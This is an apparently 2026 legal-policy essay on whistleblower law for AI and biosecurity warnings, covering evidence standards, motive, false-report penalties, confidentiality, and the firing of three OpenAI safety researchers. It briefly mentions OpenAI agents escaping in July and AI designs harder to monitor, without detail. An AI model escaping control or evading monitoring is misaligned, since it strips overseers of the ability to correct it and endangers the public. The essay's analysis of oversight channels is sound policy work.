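Connecticut's free-speech law may be more useful to the technician because it applies to private employers and does not depend on a violation. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), the state's Supreme Court held that the law can protect even what employees say as part of their jobs, if they are speaking about serious wrongdoing or a threat to health and safety rather than an ordinary policy disagreement. A biosafety officer who objects to an experiment as part of the job could rely on that ruling. Courts still weigh the employee's interest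 in speaking against the employer's interest in running its business.

President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025, on biological research may help employees indirectly. It concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly, work that could have serious consequences for society by making a pathogen deadlier or easier to transmit. The order directs officials to set up a system in which federally funded institutions must report such research, including privately funded work where the law permits. It also directs agencies to include grant terms under which an institution can lose up to five years of federal funding for a violation.

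The order has no section protecting whistleblowers, but those terms make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. That act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and forbids employers to punish employees for lawful efforts to stop a violation. Employees who win a retaliation claim get their jobs back with double back pay. If a university certified that it did no such research while one of its laboratories was preparing some, the technician could try to stop a fraud without having to estimate the odds of an epidemic. This protection applies only if the agencies write the terms into the grant and the experiment fits the definition, and scientists may well disagree about whether it does.

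Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, which he reintroduced in 2025, would create an independent board that would have to approve high-risk research on pathogens before agencies could fund it. An employee who knew that an application misdescribed the planned work could tell the board before the experiment began, and the board could refuse the funding.

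## How the law deals with mistaken and bad-faith warnings

An employee who tells a funding board that a laboratory plans a dangerous experiment may be mistaken, or may be lying to hurt a colleague. Employers worry that protecting warnings based on weaker evidence will encourage more mistaken and malicious warnings. Whether they are right depends on which inaccurate reports the law protects and how common those reports are.

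### Four kinds of reporter

Suppose four testers each tell a regulator that an AI model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. An accurate tester ran the evaluation properly, and the model does give that help. A reasonably mistaken tester also ran it properly, but the scoring software had a hidden fault and the model's answers are useless. A careless tester sincerely believes the warning but got it from office gossip and never opened the results on the shared drive, which show that the model failed to give useful help. A dishonest tester made the results up.

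| Rule | Accurate | Reasonably mistaken | Careless | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report must be correct (New York before 2022, for breaches of law) | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Reasonable belief (US federal employees, California, New York since 2022, Britain) | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Good faith, meaning honest belief (Illinois, on its wording) | Protected | Protected | Protected | Not protected |

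No rule protects people who knowingly give false warnings, and few people would want an employer to punish someone whose warning was wrong because of a hidden software fault. The dispute is about people whose warnings are wrong because they tested carelessly. Under SB 53's compromise, careless testers can use the internal channel but cannot bring a retaliation claim.

A warning about future harm can be accurate even if the harm never happens. If testers correctly identify ten separate one-in-ten risks and nobody acts on the warnings, on average only one of the ten disasters will occur. A warning's facts or its estimate of risk can still be wrong, but a single uneventful year is weak evidence that either is.

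### The disinterested observer

The main American test of reasonable belief comes from the case of John White, who supervised education services at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 the Air Force imposed quality standards on the colleges that taught there. White complained, at a meeting and in private, that it had given the colleges too little notice and that some of the standards were too burdensome. His supervisor moved him to a lower-graded post for 120 days at the same pay. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) ruled that White had reasonably believed he was disclosing gross mismanagement, because he knew the program and colleagues in similar jobs agreed with him.

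In *Lachance v. White* (1999), the Federal Circuit reversed this ruling. It held that the Board should have asked whether a disinterested observer, given the essential facts that White knew or could easily have found out, could reasonably conclude that the Air Force had grossly mismanaged the program. His colleagues' agreement was relevant but not enough. The court did not want the law to become "a weapon in arguments over policy or a shield for insubordinate conduct". In its brief in *White v. Lachance*, the Justice Department called the decision "plainly correct", and the Supreme Court declined to review it. White finally lost in *White v. Dep't of the Air Force* (2004), 12 years after his transfer.

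Congress wrote the test into the federal whistleblower statute in 2012. The Federal Circuit (2017) later described it as the test for every category of protected disclosure, including disclosures of a substantial and specific danger.

Under this test the careless tester would lose, because a look at the shared drive would have corrected the mistake. Nobody could easily have found the fault in the software, so the reasonably mistaken tester would win. The test is also worded in terms of what an observer "could" conclude, which favors employees where experts disagree.

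The standard is higher for gross mismanagement because of the rule on policy disagreements that the Board wrongly applied to the police chief's warnings. Even for these claims, the Board does not require irrefutable proof, according to Federal Times' *Gross mismanagement or simple mistake* (2014).

The 1999 opinion also made every claim harder. It required the Board to presume that officials had acted properly unless there was "irrefragable proof" (proof that nobody could refute) that they had not, and to consider the employee's personal bias or self-interest. Since Congress changed the law in 2012, substantial evidence has been enough to rebut the presumption, and a disclosure does not lose protection because of the employee's motive.

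### Mistakes and exaggeration

*Babula v Waltham Forest College* shows how a sensible person can be wrong about the law. Babula, an American, took over a business course at an English college in 2004. Students told him that their previous lecturer had used the lessons to teach religion, and had told Muslim students that he wished for an attack like September 11 in London. Babula feared that the lecturer had incited racial hatred and might commit an act of terrorism. He contacted the CIA and the FBI, and then the police.

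Two tribunals rejected his claim because they thought the lecturer had, at worst, incited religious hatred, which was not yet a crime, though few business lecturers would have known that. The Court of Appeal restored the claim, ruling that a worker who makes a reasonable mistake about the law does not lose protection.

Under earlier decisions quoted in the judgment, a worker does not have to anticipate every defense the employer might raise. But if a worker claims to have seen something and the tribunal finds that it never happened, that counts heavily against the reasonableness of the worker's belief. The more direct knowledge a worker claims, the more the accuracy of the facts matters.

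A rule against knowingly false warnings is easier to apply to what a tester observed than to what a tester predicted. A regulator can rerun a test and discover that someone invented the results. But if an employee writes that there is a 30% chance of disaster, it is hard to show that the employee privately thought it was 3%. People who use warnings strategically will therefore probably report true facts and exaggerate the odds. Under a good-faith rule, the employer would have to show what the employee really thought. A reasonable-belief standard works better here because the employee has to point to facts that could support the estimate.

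### Why most modern laws ignore motive

Until 2013, British workers generally needed good faith as well as a reasonable belief to be protected, and the courts considered a worker's motive when judging good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), the Court of Appeal ruled against an administrator who had accused her manager of fraud. She reasonably believed the accusation, but the tribunal had found that she made it out of personal antagonism toward him. An employer could therefore lawfully punish a worker for a well-founded warning if it could show that the worker had acted out of personal dislike.

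Since the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, workers no longer have to show good faith to win a claim, but the tribunal may reduce their compensation by up to 25% if they acted in bad faith. The Act also began requiring workers to reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, which excludes many private grievances.

The preamble to the European Union's whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), describes the reporter's motives as irrelevant to protection. The main reason is that a defective product is just as dangerous if the person who reports it hates the manager. People with a grievance may also be the only ones willing to speak, and months of being ignored will have made almost anyone angry by the time they go to a regulator. If motive mattered, employers would have good reason to search old emails for signs of resentment. France had a similar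 problem with its requirement that whistleblowers be disinterested, which it dropped in 2022.

Employers object that a law which ignores motive helps people who use warnings for leverage, such as an employee who expects to be fired for poor work. They are partly right, because the law does protect this employee if the warning meets the standard, but only against punishment for the warning. An employer that had already documented the poor work can use those records in its defense, as the Army did against Braga, the body-armor designer.

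The objection is stronger when the employer had good reasons but wrote nothing down. American employers often have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, and a small company with poor records may settle a case it deserved to win. The British reduction is a reasonable compromise, although the parties still argue about motive at a later stage.

Motive can still be evidence of dishonesty. If an employee writes to a friend that the test results are invented but will ruin a rival's promotion, the message shows that the employee did not believe the warning. The employee is unprotected under either standard of belief, regardless of how the law treats motive.

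### Penalties for false reports

An employee who knowingly makes a false report usually loses whistleblower protection, including its protection against dismissal. Article 23 of the EU directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information, and to provide for compensation for the damage they cause. The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", the same standard the article sets for penalties on employers who retaliate.

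The directive treats carelessness more leniently than lying. Its preamble excludes "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay" from protection, but the penalties in Article 23 apply only to people who knew their information was false. A careless tester could therefore lose their job but would not face those penalties.

In the United States, the sanction under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is much smaller. If the Department of Labor finds that an employee's retaliation complaint is frivolous or in bad faith, it may order the employee to pay up to $1,000 toward the employer's legal fees, which would cover perhaps an hour or two of a senior lawyer's time. An employee who gave a false warning but never complained of retaliation would pay nothing, because the sanction applies only to the complaint.

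A larger fee might deter some bad complaints, but it would also frighten people with honest claims that they expect to lose, and most claims fail. The criminal law is a more serious deterrent. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime, usually with a maximum sentence of five years.

### How often reports are right

The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX, which sells hotline software to employers. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. For each organization, NAVEX calculated the share of allegations that investigators found at least partly correct, leaving out those on which they reached no conclusion. The median was 44%, down from 46% the year before. The middle half of organizations ranged from 28% to 62%, so the result may depend a good deal on who investigates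 and how.

The other 56% were not necessarily false, much less dishonest. Employers investigate these reports themselves and may not look very hard, and evidence may have disappeared. The median substantiation rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones, perhaps partly because anonymous reporters are harder to question. NAVEX has no category for knowingly false reports, so its figures don't measure how common lying is. Any estimate would be uncertain, since investigators would have to establish what the reporter knew as well as what happened.

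The rates vary greatly by subject. Across all the organizations combined, investigators confirmed 83% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, 69% of reports about product quality and safety, and 64% about health and safety. They confirmed only 32% of discrimination reports and 16% of retaliation reports. People may be more accurate about physical hazards than about their managers' reasons, or hazards may be easier to confirm. Either explanation is mildly encouraging for people who warn of danger. But most of these hazards are probably familiar ones that an investigator can inspect, and the category of imminent threats includes assaults that have already happened.

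Government figures mostly measure whether an employer unlawfully punished someone, so they are poor evidence of whether the original warning was correct. In fiscal year 2023, OSHA, which handles retaliation complaints under many federal laws, made 3,649 determinations. It found merit in 23 complaints and dismissed 2,154. Another 868 ended in settlements, and employees withdrew 562. Employees took the remaining 42 to federal court.

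| Retaliation complaints to OSHA | Determinations | Merit | Settled | Merit or settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All laws, fiscal 2023 | 3,649 | 23 | 868 | 24% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, fiscal 2018–2023 | 803 | 9 | 156 | 21% |
| Six environmental laws, fiscal 2018–2023 | 278 | 11 | 59 | 25% |

The success rate seems to have changed little over the years. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that whistleblowers had a favorable outcome in 21% of the complaints OSHA closed in fiscal 2007, or perhaps 19% after allowing for recording errors. A settlement does not establish who was right, and neither does a dismissed complaint, because an employee whose warning was accurate may have filed too late or failed to show that the warning led to the firing.

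Federal employees do little better. According to the MSPB's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), its judges decided 512 individual right of action appeals, the type that whistleblowers bring after going to the Office of Special Counsel. The judges dismissed 330, the parties settled 88, and the judges decided the remaining 94 on the merits, so employees won at most 18% of the appeals. They almost certainly won far fewer, since the judges reversed the agency in about 12% of merits decisions across all types of appeal.

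The Office of Special Counsel also receives disclosures of wrongdoing and danger. In fiscal 2025 it closed 2,609 disclosure cases and issued 49 reports to the president and Congress, according to its *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The reports equal about 2% of the closed cases, but that isn't the share of disclosures that were accurate, because the office can close a case for many reasons. In one successful case, employees at an agricultural research center in Beltsville, Maryland, reported fire-suppression systems that did not work, among other hazards. Investigators confirmed the allegations without waiting for a fire.

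The office's figures also suggest that the number of complaints depends on more than the wording of the law. Complaints about prohibited personnel practices, which include retaliation, rose from 4,017 in fiscal 2024 to more than 6,570 in fiscal 2025, although Congress had not lowered the threshold. The MSPB reported a surge in appeals about layoffs and the dismissal of probationary employees in the same year. Those layoffs and dismissals probably explain much of the increase in complaints.

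Strategic or obsessive reporters can swamp an office. In fiscal 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards for information about securities fraud, received 24,980 tips. NAVEX's *Two individuals distorted the SEC Office of the Whistleblower report* noted that over 14,000 of them came from two people. Officials can group the reports of someone who sends thousands, so the volume is less alarming than it looks.

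None of these figures measures the accuracy of warnings about future harm. Researchers could measure it by giving experts a sample of warnings, without telling them what happened afterwards, and asking them whether the reported facts were correct and whether they justified the concern.

### When a lower threshold is worth its cost

Without such a study, arithmetic can show how accurate the warnings would need to be to justify the cost of checking them. Suppose a lower threshold brings a regulator 100 additional reports, and a specialist team checks each one for $200,000, or $20 million in total. A report counts as sound if the danger is real and the check leads the company to remove it. The table shows the value of the harm averted, minus the cost of the checks, for different numbers of sound reports.

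| Sound reports out of 100 | $1 million averted by each | $10 million averted by each | $100 million averted by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +$20 million | +$380 million | +$3,980 million |
| 10 | −$10 million | +$80 million | +$980 million |
| 1 | −$19 million | −$10 million | +$80 million |

Checking reports is worth the cost when the share of reports that are sound is greater than the cost of one check divided by the harm that one sound report averts. If a check costs $200,000 and a sound report averts $10 million in expected harm, such as a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster, more than 2% of reports must be sound. Investigators confirm hotline reports at far higher rates. If product delays raised the cost of checking to $2 million per report, more than 20% would have to be sound, and checking 100 reports of which ten were sound would lose $100 million.

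The regulator should judge the lower threshold only by the additional reports it brings in. Suppose the stricter rule produced 50 reports, 25 of them sound, and the lower threshold added 100 more, 10 of them sound. The share of sound reports would fall from 50% to 23%. But if each check costs $200,000 and each sound report is worth $10 million, the additional reports would leave the public $80 million better off.

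A quick first look would improve these results. If officials could spend $10,000 on each report and correctly discard 80 of the 100, the total cost would fall from $20 million to $5 million. A single sound report worth $10 million would then justify the expense, provided officials knew enough not to discard it.

The calculation overstates how much harm the lower threshold averts, because some of the 100 employees would have spoken without legal protection. It also leaves out costs to employers, who would have to defend more lawsuits and sometimes keep people they had good reason to dismiss. But protecting a reporter does not oblige a regulator to investigate every report, so a regulator short of money could leave the weakest ones unchecked.

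The figures also depend on specialists checking a warning before the public hears about it. If a mistaken warning appears in a newspaper first, the company may lose customers who do not return after the check shows the product was safe.

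## Who may be told: confidentiality, regulators and the public

A regulator with technical staff can check a warning before acting on it, whereas a newspaper's readers may act before anyone has checked it. A legislature concerned about poorly supported warnings could therefore protect employees who take them to a manager or regulator, but set a higher standard for protecting those who go to the press. This compromise depends on whether contracts and trade-secret law allow employees to tell a regulator, and on whether the regulator can act on what it learns.

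### Nondisclosure agreements and trade secrets

Technology companies often require staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, promising not to share confidential information outside the company. American law usually lets people sign away their rights, unless the contract would violate an important public policy. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts sometimes use this exception to refuse to enforce an agreement against a legitimate whistleblower. Because employees cannot know in advance whether a court will refuse, an agreement can deter them even if the company would lose in court. Some companies write very broad agreements out of caution, with no wish to silence anyone.

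A few laws limit confidentiality agreements. Since 2011, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule has barred anyone from using them to impede reports to the Commission about possible securities violations. Lawyers for OpenAI employees relied on this rule when they complained about the company's exit agreements in 2024. Section 1102.5 forbids policies that prevent reports of law-breaking, and SB 53 extends the ban to contracts that stop its covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger. If an engineer outside that group wants to tell California's attorney general about a danger that breaks no law, no statute clearly overrides the agreement.

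Trade-secret law applies even to an employee who has signed nothing. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company can sue an employee who wrongfully discloses one, and in some cases the government can prosecute. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act.

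The immunity does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law. If the tester in the bioweapons example knows that no law forbids the release, there is no suspected violation to report, and a confidential letter to a public-health official could expose the tester to a lawsuit. Prosecution is much less likely, because the government would have to prove that the tester intended to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner. An employee who reports a suspected violation partly to draw attention to a danger might also be unprotected, because the immunity covers only disclosures made "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation.

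An employee can reduce the risk by leaving the secrets out, although a company might claim that even a safeguard's failure rate is a secret. Congress could solve more of the problem by adding a few words to extend the immunity to disclosures about suspected dangers to public health or safety. The disclosure would still have to be confidential, so the immunity would not protect anyone who sold or published the information.

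### The companies' case for a small audience

Companies reasonably fear that their secrets will be stolen and that hazardous information will be published. The fear about secrets is stronger for AI than for most products, because a thief can copy a model file at almost no cost.

A leak can also set back safety work. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The Information had earlier reported on supposed new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the researchers denied being the source and wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. Competitors will probably tell each other less about their safety problems if they expect the details to appear in the news.

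These arguments count mainly against publication, and are weaker when the employee publishes a conclusion without the method behind it. People deciding whether to trust a product need to know that its safeguards often fail, but they do not need the prompts that defeat them. A law could protect publishing the conclusion but not the method, though people would dispute how to treat details that help both the public and criminals.

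### When European law lets a worker go public

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 sets stricter conditions for disclosures to a regulator on an official list (a "prescribed person") than for disclosures to the employer, and the strictest conditions for disclosures to anybody else.

| Recipient | What the worker must reasonably believe | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The information tends to show a breach or danger, and the disclosure is in the public interest | None |
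| Prescribed regulator | The same, and that the information is substantially true and concerns a matter the regulator covers | None |
| Anyone else, including the press | The same as for the employer, and that the information is substantially true | No personal gain, and the disclosure is reasonable. The worker must also have reported the matter before, or reasonably fear retaliation or, where no regulator covers the subject, the loss of evidence |
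| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | The same as for the employer, and that the information is substantially true | No personal gain, and the disclosure is reasonable |

A tribunal judging whether a disclosure to the press was reasonable considers who received it, how serious the failure was, and what the employer did about earlier reports. An agreement is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

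British law protects a warning only if the danger is "likely", and it applies this test at every level of disclosure, even a report to the worker's own manager. The law also limits whom workers with weak evidence can tell and still be protected. A legislature could keep the British levels but drop "likely" from the lower ones, where a mistaken warning does little harm.

Under Article 15 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a person who has reported to the authorities, with or without an internal report first, may go public if no appropriate action is taken within three months, or six in justified cases. A company could release a model before that period ends. The Directive lets a person skip the wait if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it could cause irreversible damage. They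 may also skip it if they could face retaliation for going to the authorities, or if the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach effectively.

The words "may constitute" make this exception suitable for uncertain harm, but the information must still concern a breach. The Directive is more generous than American law about secrets. People who meet its conditions are not liable for a disclosure, even of trade secrets, if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal the breach.

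The European Court of Human Rights does not require a breach of the law to protect a disclosure. Iacob Guja, who ran the press office of Moldova's chief prosecutor, lost his job after giving a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians were interfering in criminal cases. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the court ruled unanimously that his dismissal violated his freedom of expression. It considered whether he had another effective channel, how much the public interest mattered, whether the information was authentic, how much damage the disclosure did, why he made it, and how severe the punishment was. Moldovan law gave him no procedure for reporting the matter, and his superiors had held the letters for months without acting.

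*Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021) concerned a whistleblower's duty to check information before reporting it. Lothar Gawlik, the deputy chief physician at a hospital, found electronic records that made him suspect a colleague of killing patients with morphine. He went to the public prosecutor without looking at the paper files, which would have shown him that the treatment was proper palliative care, and the hospital dismissed him. The court accepted that he had no improper motives but upheld the dismissal because he had not verified the information as far as the circumstances permitted.

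Gawlik was expected to check his accusation even though he took it to a prosecutor and not a journalist. That is fair, because such an accusation can ruin a named person even if only officials hear it. A warning about an AI model usually accuses nobody of a crime, so a court could reasonably expect less checking before a confidential report. The duty also depends on what the employee can check. A tester should read the company's own results before contacting anyone, but cannot be expected to find out whether a terrorist would succeed with the model's advice.

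The court went furthest in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns, after another employee's leak had exposed the tax arrangements of multinational companies. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The Grand Chamber held by 12 votes to 5 that this violated his freedom of expression. It said a disclosure can be in the public interest if it concerns unlawful acts, lawful but reprehensible acts, or a matter that prompts debate about whether the public is being harmed. The public interest usually weighs most for unlawful acts and least for matters of debate.

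A warning that a lawful AI model is dangerous would fit at least the last category. But the court weighs all the factors together after the disclosure, so an employee who is about to call a journalist cannot be confident of the result. The judgments also bind only countries that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so they help a tester in London but not one in San Francisco.

### Going public in the United States

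Federal law protects "any disclosure" by a civil servant that meets its tests, including a disclosure to the press, unless a statute specifically prohibits it or an executive order requires secrecy. A civil servant who talks to a newspaper does not need stronger evidence than one who talks to an inspector general. Chambers made her remarks about the Park Police to the *Washington Post*, and the Federal Circuit protected one of them. MacLean, the air marshal, told a reporter at MSNBC. Ganz and Koch, in their guide to AI whistleblowing law, therefore go too far in calling legal protection for public disclosures unprecedented in the United States.

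Federal law does not always protect private-sector employees who go to the press. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to federal agencies, to Congress and to people inside the company with the relevant authority. Boeing fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weaknesses in the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing Co.* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the Act did not protect them because it does not cover reports to the press. However, in *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction Co.* (1982), a federal court in Kansas held that workplace-safety law protected an employee who had spoken to a newspaper.

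Congress could therefore protect some disclosures to the press by building on the existing civil-service rule, but that rule would be a poor model for AI companies unless Congress added an exception for technical secrets. Protection under such a rule can also be slow, as Chambers waited more than six years for the Board to order her reinstatement.

Jacob Coxon had already resigned as an engineer at Anthropic when he gave one of the most prominent public warnings of 2026. He left in September and explained why on social media. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity to leave. On October 5 he testified to the New York City Council, alongside former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that he said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, which could end in human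 extinction.

Coxon's testimony would have been hard to bring within any American whistleblower law, although news reports call him a whistleblower. It was a forecast about a whole industry, closer to the Senate committee's example of an official who complains in general terms about the environment than to its example of the reactor engineer. The reports also describe a resignation and no retaliation, so he had little need of the law's protection. His loss was the equity he chose to give up, which a ban on retaliation would not repay.

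Coxon's public warning still got results that a confidential report probably would not have. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that members of Congress called for new rules after he went public. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development should slow down, according to ABC News. His warning was not the only cause, because the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and further break-ins had already alarmed people. But officials may ignore a warning until the public has heard it, which is an important objection to narrow channels.

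At the hearing, Council Speaker Julie Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable." An employee who warned of a 1% risk could quote that answer to show that the concern was reasonable.

Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The invitation itself gives no legal protection, but New York's whistleblower law covers reports to elected local bodies, so an employee who reported a substantial and specific danger to the council could rely on it. They would have to try to tell the employer first, unless the danger was imminent and serious or another exception applied.

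### Warnings that are part of the job

AI companies pay safety testers to find faults and describe them to colleagues. Courts have often been reluctant to protect speech that is part of an employee's job. *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) concerned a Los Angeles prosecutor who wrote a memo saying that a police affidavit contained serious misstatements, and who said his superiors punished him for it. The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. In 2001, the Federal Circuit had similarly read the federal whistleblower statute to exclude reports that employees made through normal channels as part of their normal duties.

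An exception for duty speech takes protection away from the people most likely to find a danger. It also means that a tester who wants legal protection would be better off going around the company's procedures than following them. Employers have a reasonable concern, however, that if every memo by a tester is a protected disclosure, a tester who writes bad memos can claim that any dismissal was retaliation.

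Legislators have mostly sided with employees. In 2012, Congress extended the federal statute to disclosures that employees make in the normal course of their duties, though those whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also show that the agency acted in reprisal. Section 1102.5 protects disclosures whether or not they are part of the job. SB 53's danger provision covers only employees who are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would protect hardly anyone if it excluded disclosures made as part of the job.

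The remaining difficulty is who may receive the warning. A tester's job may include talking to people outside the company, such as independent evaluators, whom the statutes do not mention.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, while it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which largely means being able to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

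The company dismissed all three around the beginning of October 2026. It said a thorough investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain in detail what the researchers had done (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

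The researchers dispute this. According to ABC News, Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by whistleblower advocates, reports that Balesni was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". In their letter, the researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while it was under way. They added that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed.

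Wang's case was different. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the researchers say she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. The researchers say she told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders cannot judge these accounts without seeing the messages. A sincere safety researcher can still share something that a reasonable policy forbids. But if Korbak and Balesni are right about why they lost their jobs, OpenAI dismissed them for how they talked to outside experts, and talking to outside experts was at least part of their work.

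American whistleblower law would give them only limited help even if their account is accurate. METR is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI, so it is not among the recipients listed in section 1102.5 or SB 53. On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Such access would not legally make an evaluator's staff employees of the company, and they would still not be listed recipients. Balesni's conversations with executives and board members could better support a claim, because those people have authority inside the company. He would still have to show that he had told them about a violation or a catastrophic danger, and that this contributed to his dismissal.

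A legislature could add to the list of people and bodies who may be told any outside evaluator that the company has engaged to examine its models. This would pose little risk to the company's secrets, since the company already trusts that evaluator. Evaluators that the company has not engaged are a harder case, because if the law covered them too, an employee could choose a friendly organization and call it an expert.

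In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to carry out its plan to embed outside auditors and to state clearly how employees may work with safety organizations. They did not ask for money or their jobs back. They said that people still at the company no longer knew what was allowed. Clear rules would help the company too, since a dismissal is easier to justify under a written policy that everyone understood. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported on October 31 that 20 House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. By early December there appeared to be no public report of a legal claim by any of the three researchers.

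### Whether the recipient can act

Narrow channels are a good substitute for publicity only if the recipients can act on the warning. Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of being sound, and acting on a sound warning would avert $200 million of harm. The warning also reveals a trade secret worth $300 million. If a regulator has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, telling the regulator costs $3 million on average. If the regulator has a 50% chance of acting on a sound warning, the expected benefit is $10 million, well above that cost. If the chance is only 5%, the expected benefit falls to $1 million and the report isn't worth the risk to the secret.

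Publishing everything would be far worse in this example. Even if publication made action certain, the expected benefit would be $20 million, while the company would lose a secret worth $300 million. The $300 million overstates the loss to society, because competitors gain some of what the company loses. Still, the example suggests that legislators should make regulators more capable before they widen the audience for disclosures.

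American agencies currently have limited power and expertise in this area. In its analysis of SB 53, the Institute for Law & AI found that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, so it is no better placed than the attorney general to act when nobody has broken a law. As of early 2026, no federal authority had established jurisdiction over these risks. The Institute called on both state offices to obtain specialist expertise.

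In California, companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but an employee who warns of a catastrophic danger that involves no violation must go to the attorney general or a federal authority to be protected. Unless these offices share what they receive, officials may miss the connection between a company's report and an employee's warning. The Act also does not require these outside channels to keep a reporter anonymous.

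Individual legislators can attract attention but have little power to obtain documents. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on August 10 to ask about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The company replied three weeks later, but Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted, and he wrote again. A whistleblower who took the logs to a member of Congress might achieve more than the member's letters, but it is unclear whether SB 53 would protect that person.

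METR has the expertise these officials lack. It published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, but it can examine a company's systems only with the company's consent. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September also relies on company consent. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which means no official can enforce them. An evaluator that angers a company may lose its access, and the employees who deal with the evaluator may worry about their jobs.

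The EU's AI Office can act on evidence of danger in ways that California's attorney general probably cannot. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw the model. A panel of scientists can alert it to a model they suspect poses a concrete risk across the EU.

California protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but no official there has a clear power to act on them. Europe has an office with that power but protects only reports of breaches.

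## How each standard would treat a warning about an untested AI capability

Whether the law protects a warning depends on where the employee works and how good the evidence is. The tester in the bioweapons example fears that a new AI model can help a user make a biological weapon. The company plans to release the model without further tests, no rule forbids the release, and the company has published nothing false. The tester warns an official in confidence, and the company admits firing the tester for it. A court then has to decide only whether the warning was a protected disclosure.

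The tester might have any of four kinds of evidence. The first is a hunch, based only on chatting with the new model and finding it much cleverer than the last one. The second is a trend. The tester knows that three earlier models scored 30%, 50% and 70% on the company's questions about making a dangerous pathogen, and that the company takes extra precautions at 80%, but nobody has asked the new model those questions. The third is a partial test. The team has tested the model on two of the five stages of making a biological weapon, and it gave useful help with both in 9 of 50 attempts, despite its safeguards. The tester has also written down who could use that help and how. The fourth is a full test. The team has tested the model on all five stages, and outside biologists rated its help as effective, but managers reply that the test was unrealistic because most users lack laboratory skills.

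### A credible-risk test made from existing rules

No American statute has a general credible-risk standard, but a legislature could assemble one from existing rules. It could take the standard of evidence from the EPA's chemical reporting rule, under which information can reasonably support a conclusion without being complete. It could require an explanation of how the harm could happen, with some evidence for each step, as the Department of Labor's decisions on environmental complaints do. It could accept a lower probability for a graver harm, following the lead-in-gasoline case, *Ethyl*. It could also limit disclosures to recipients who can keep a secret, as the health-privacy exception and the trade-secret immunity do.

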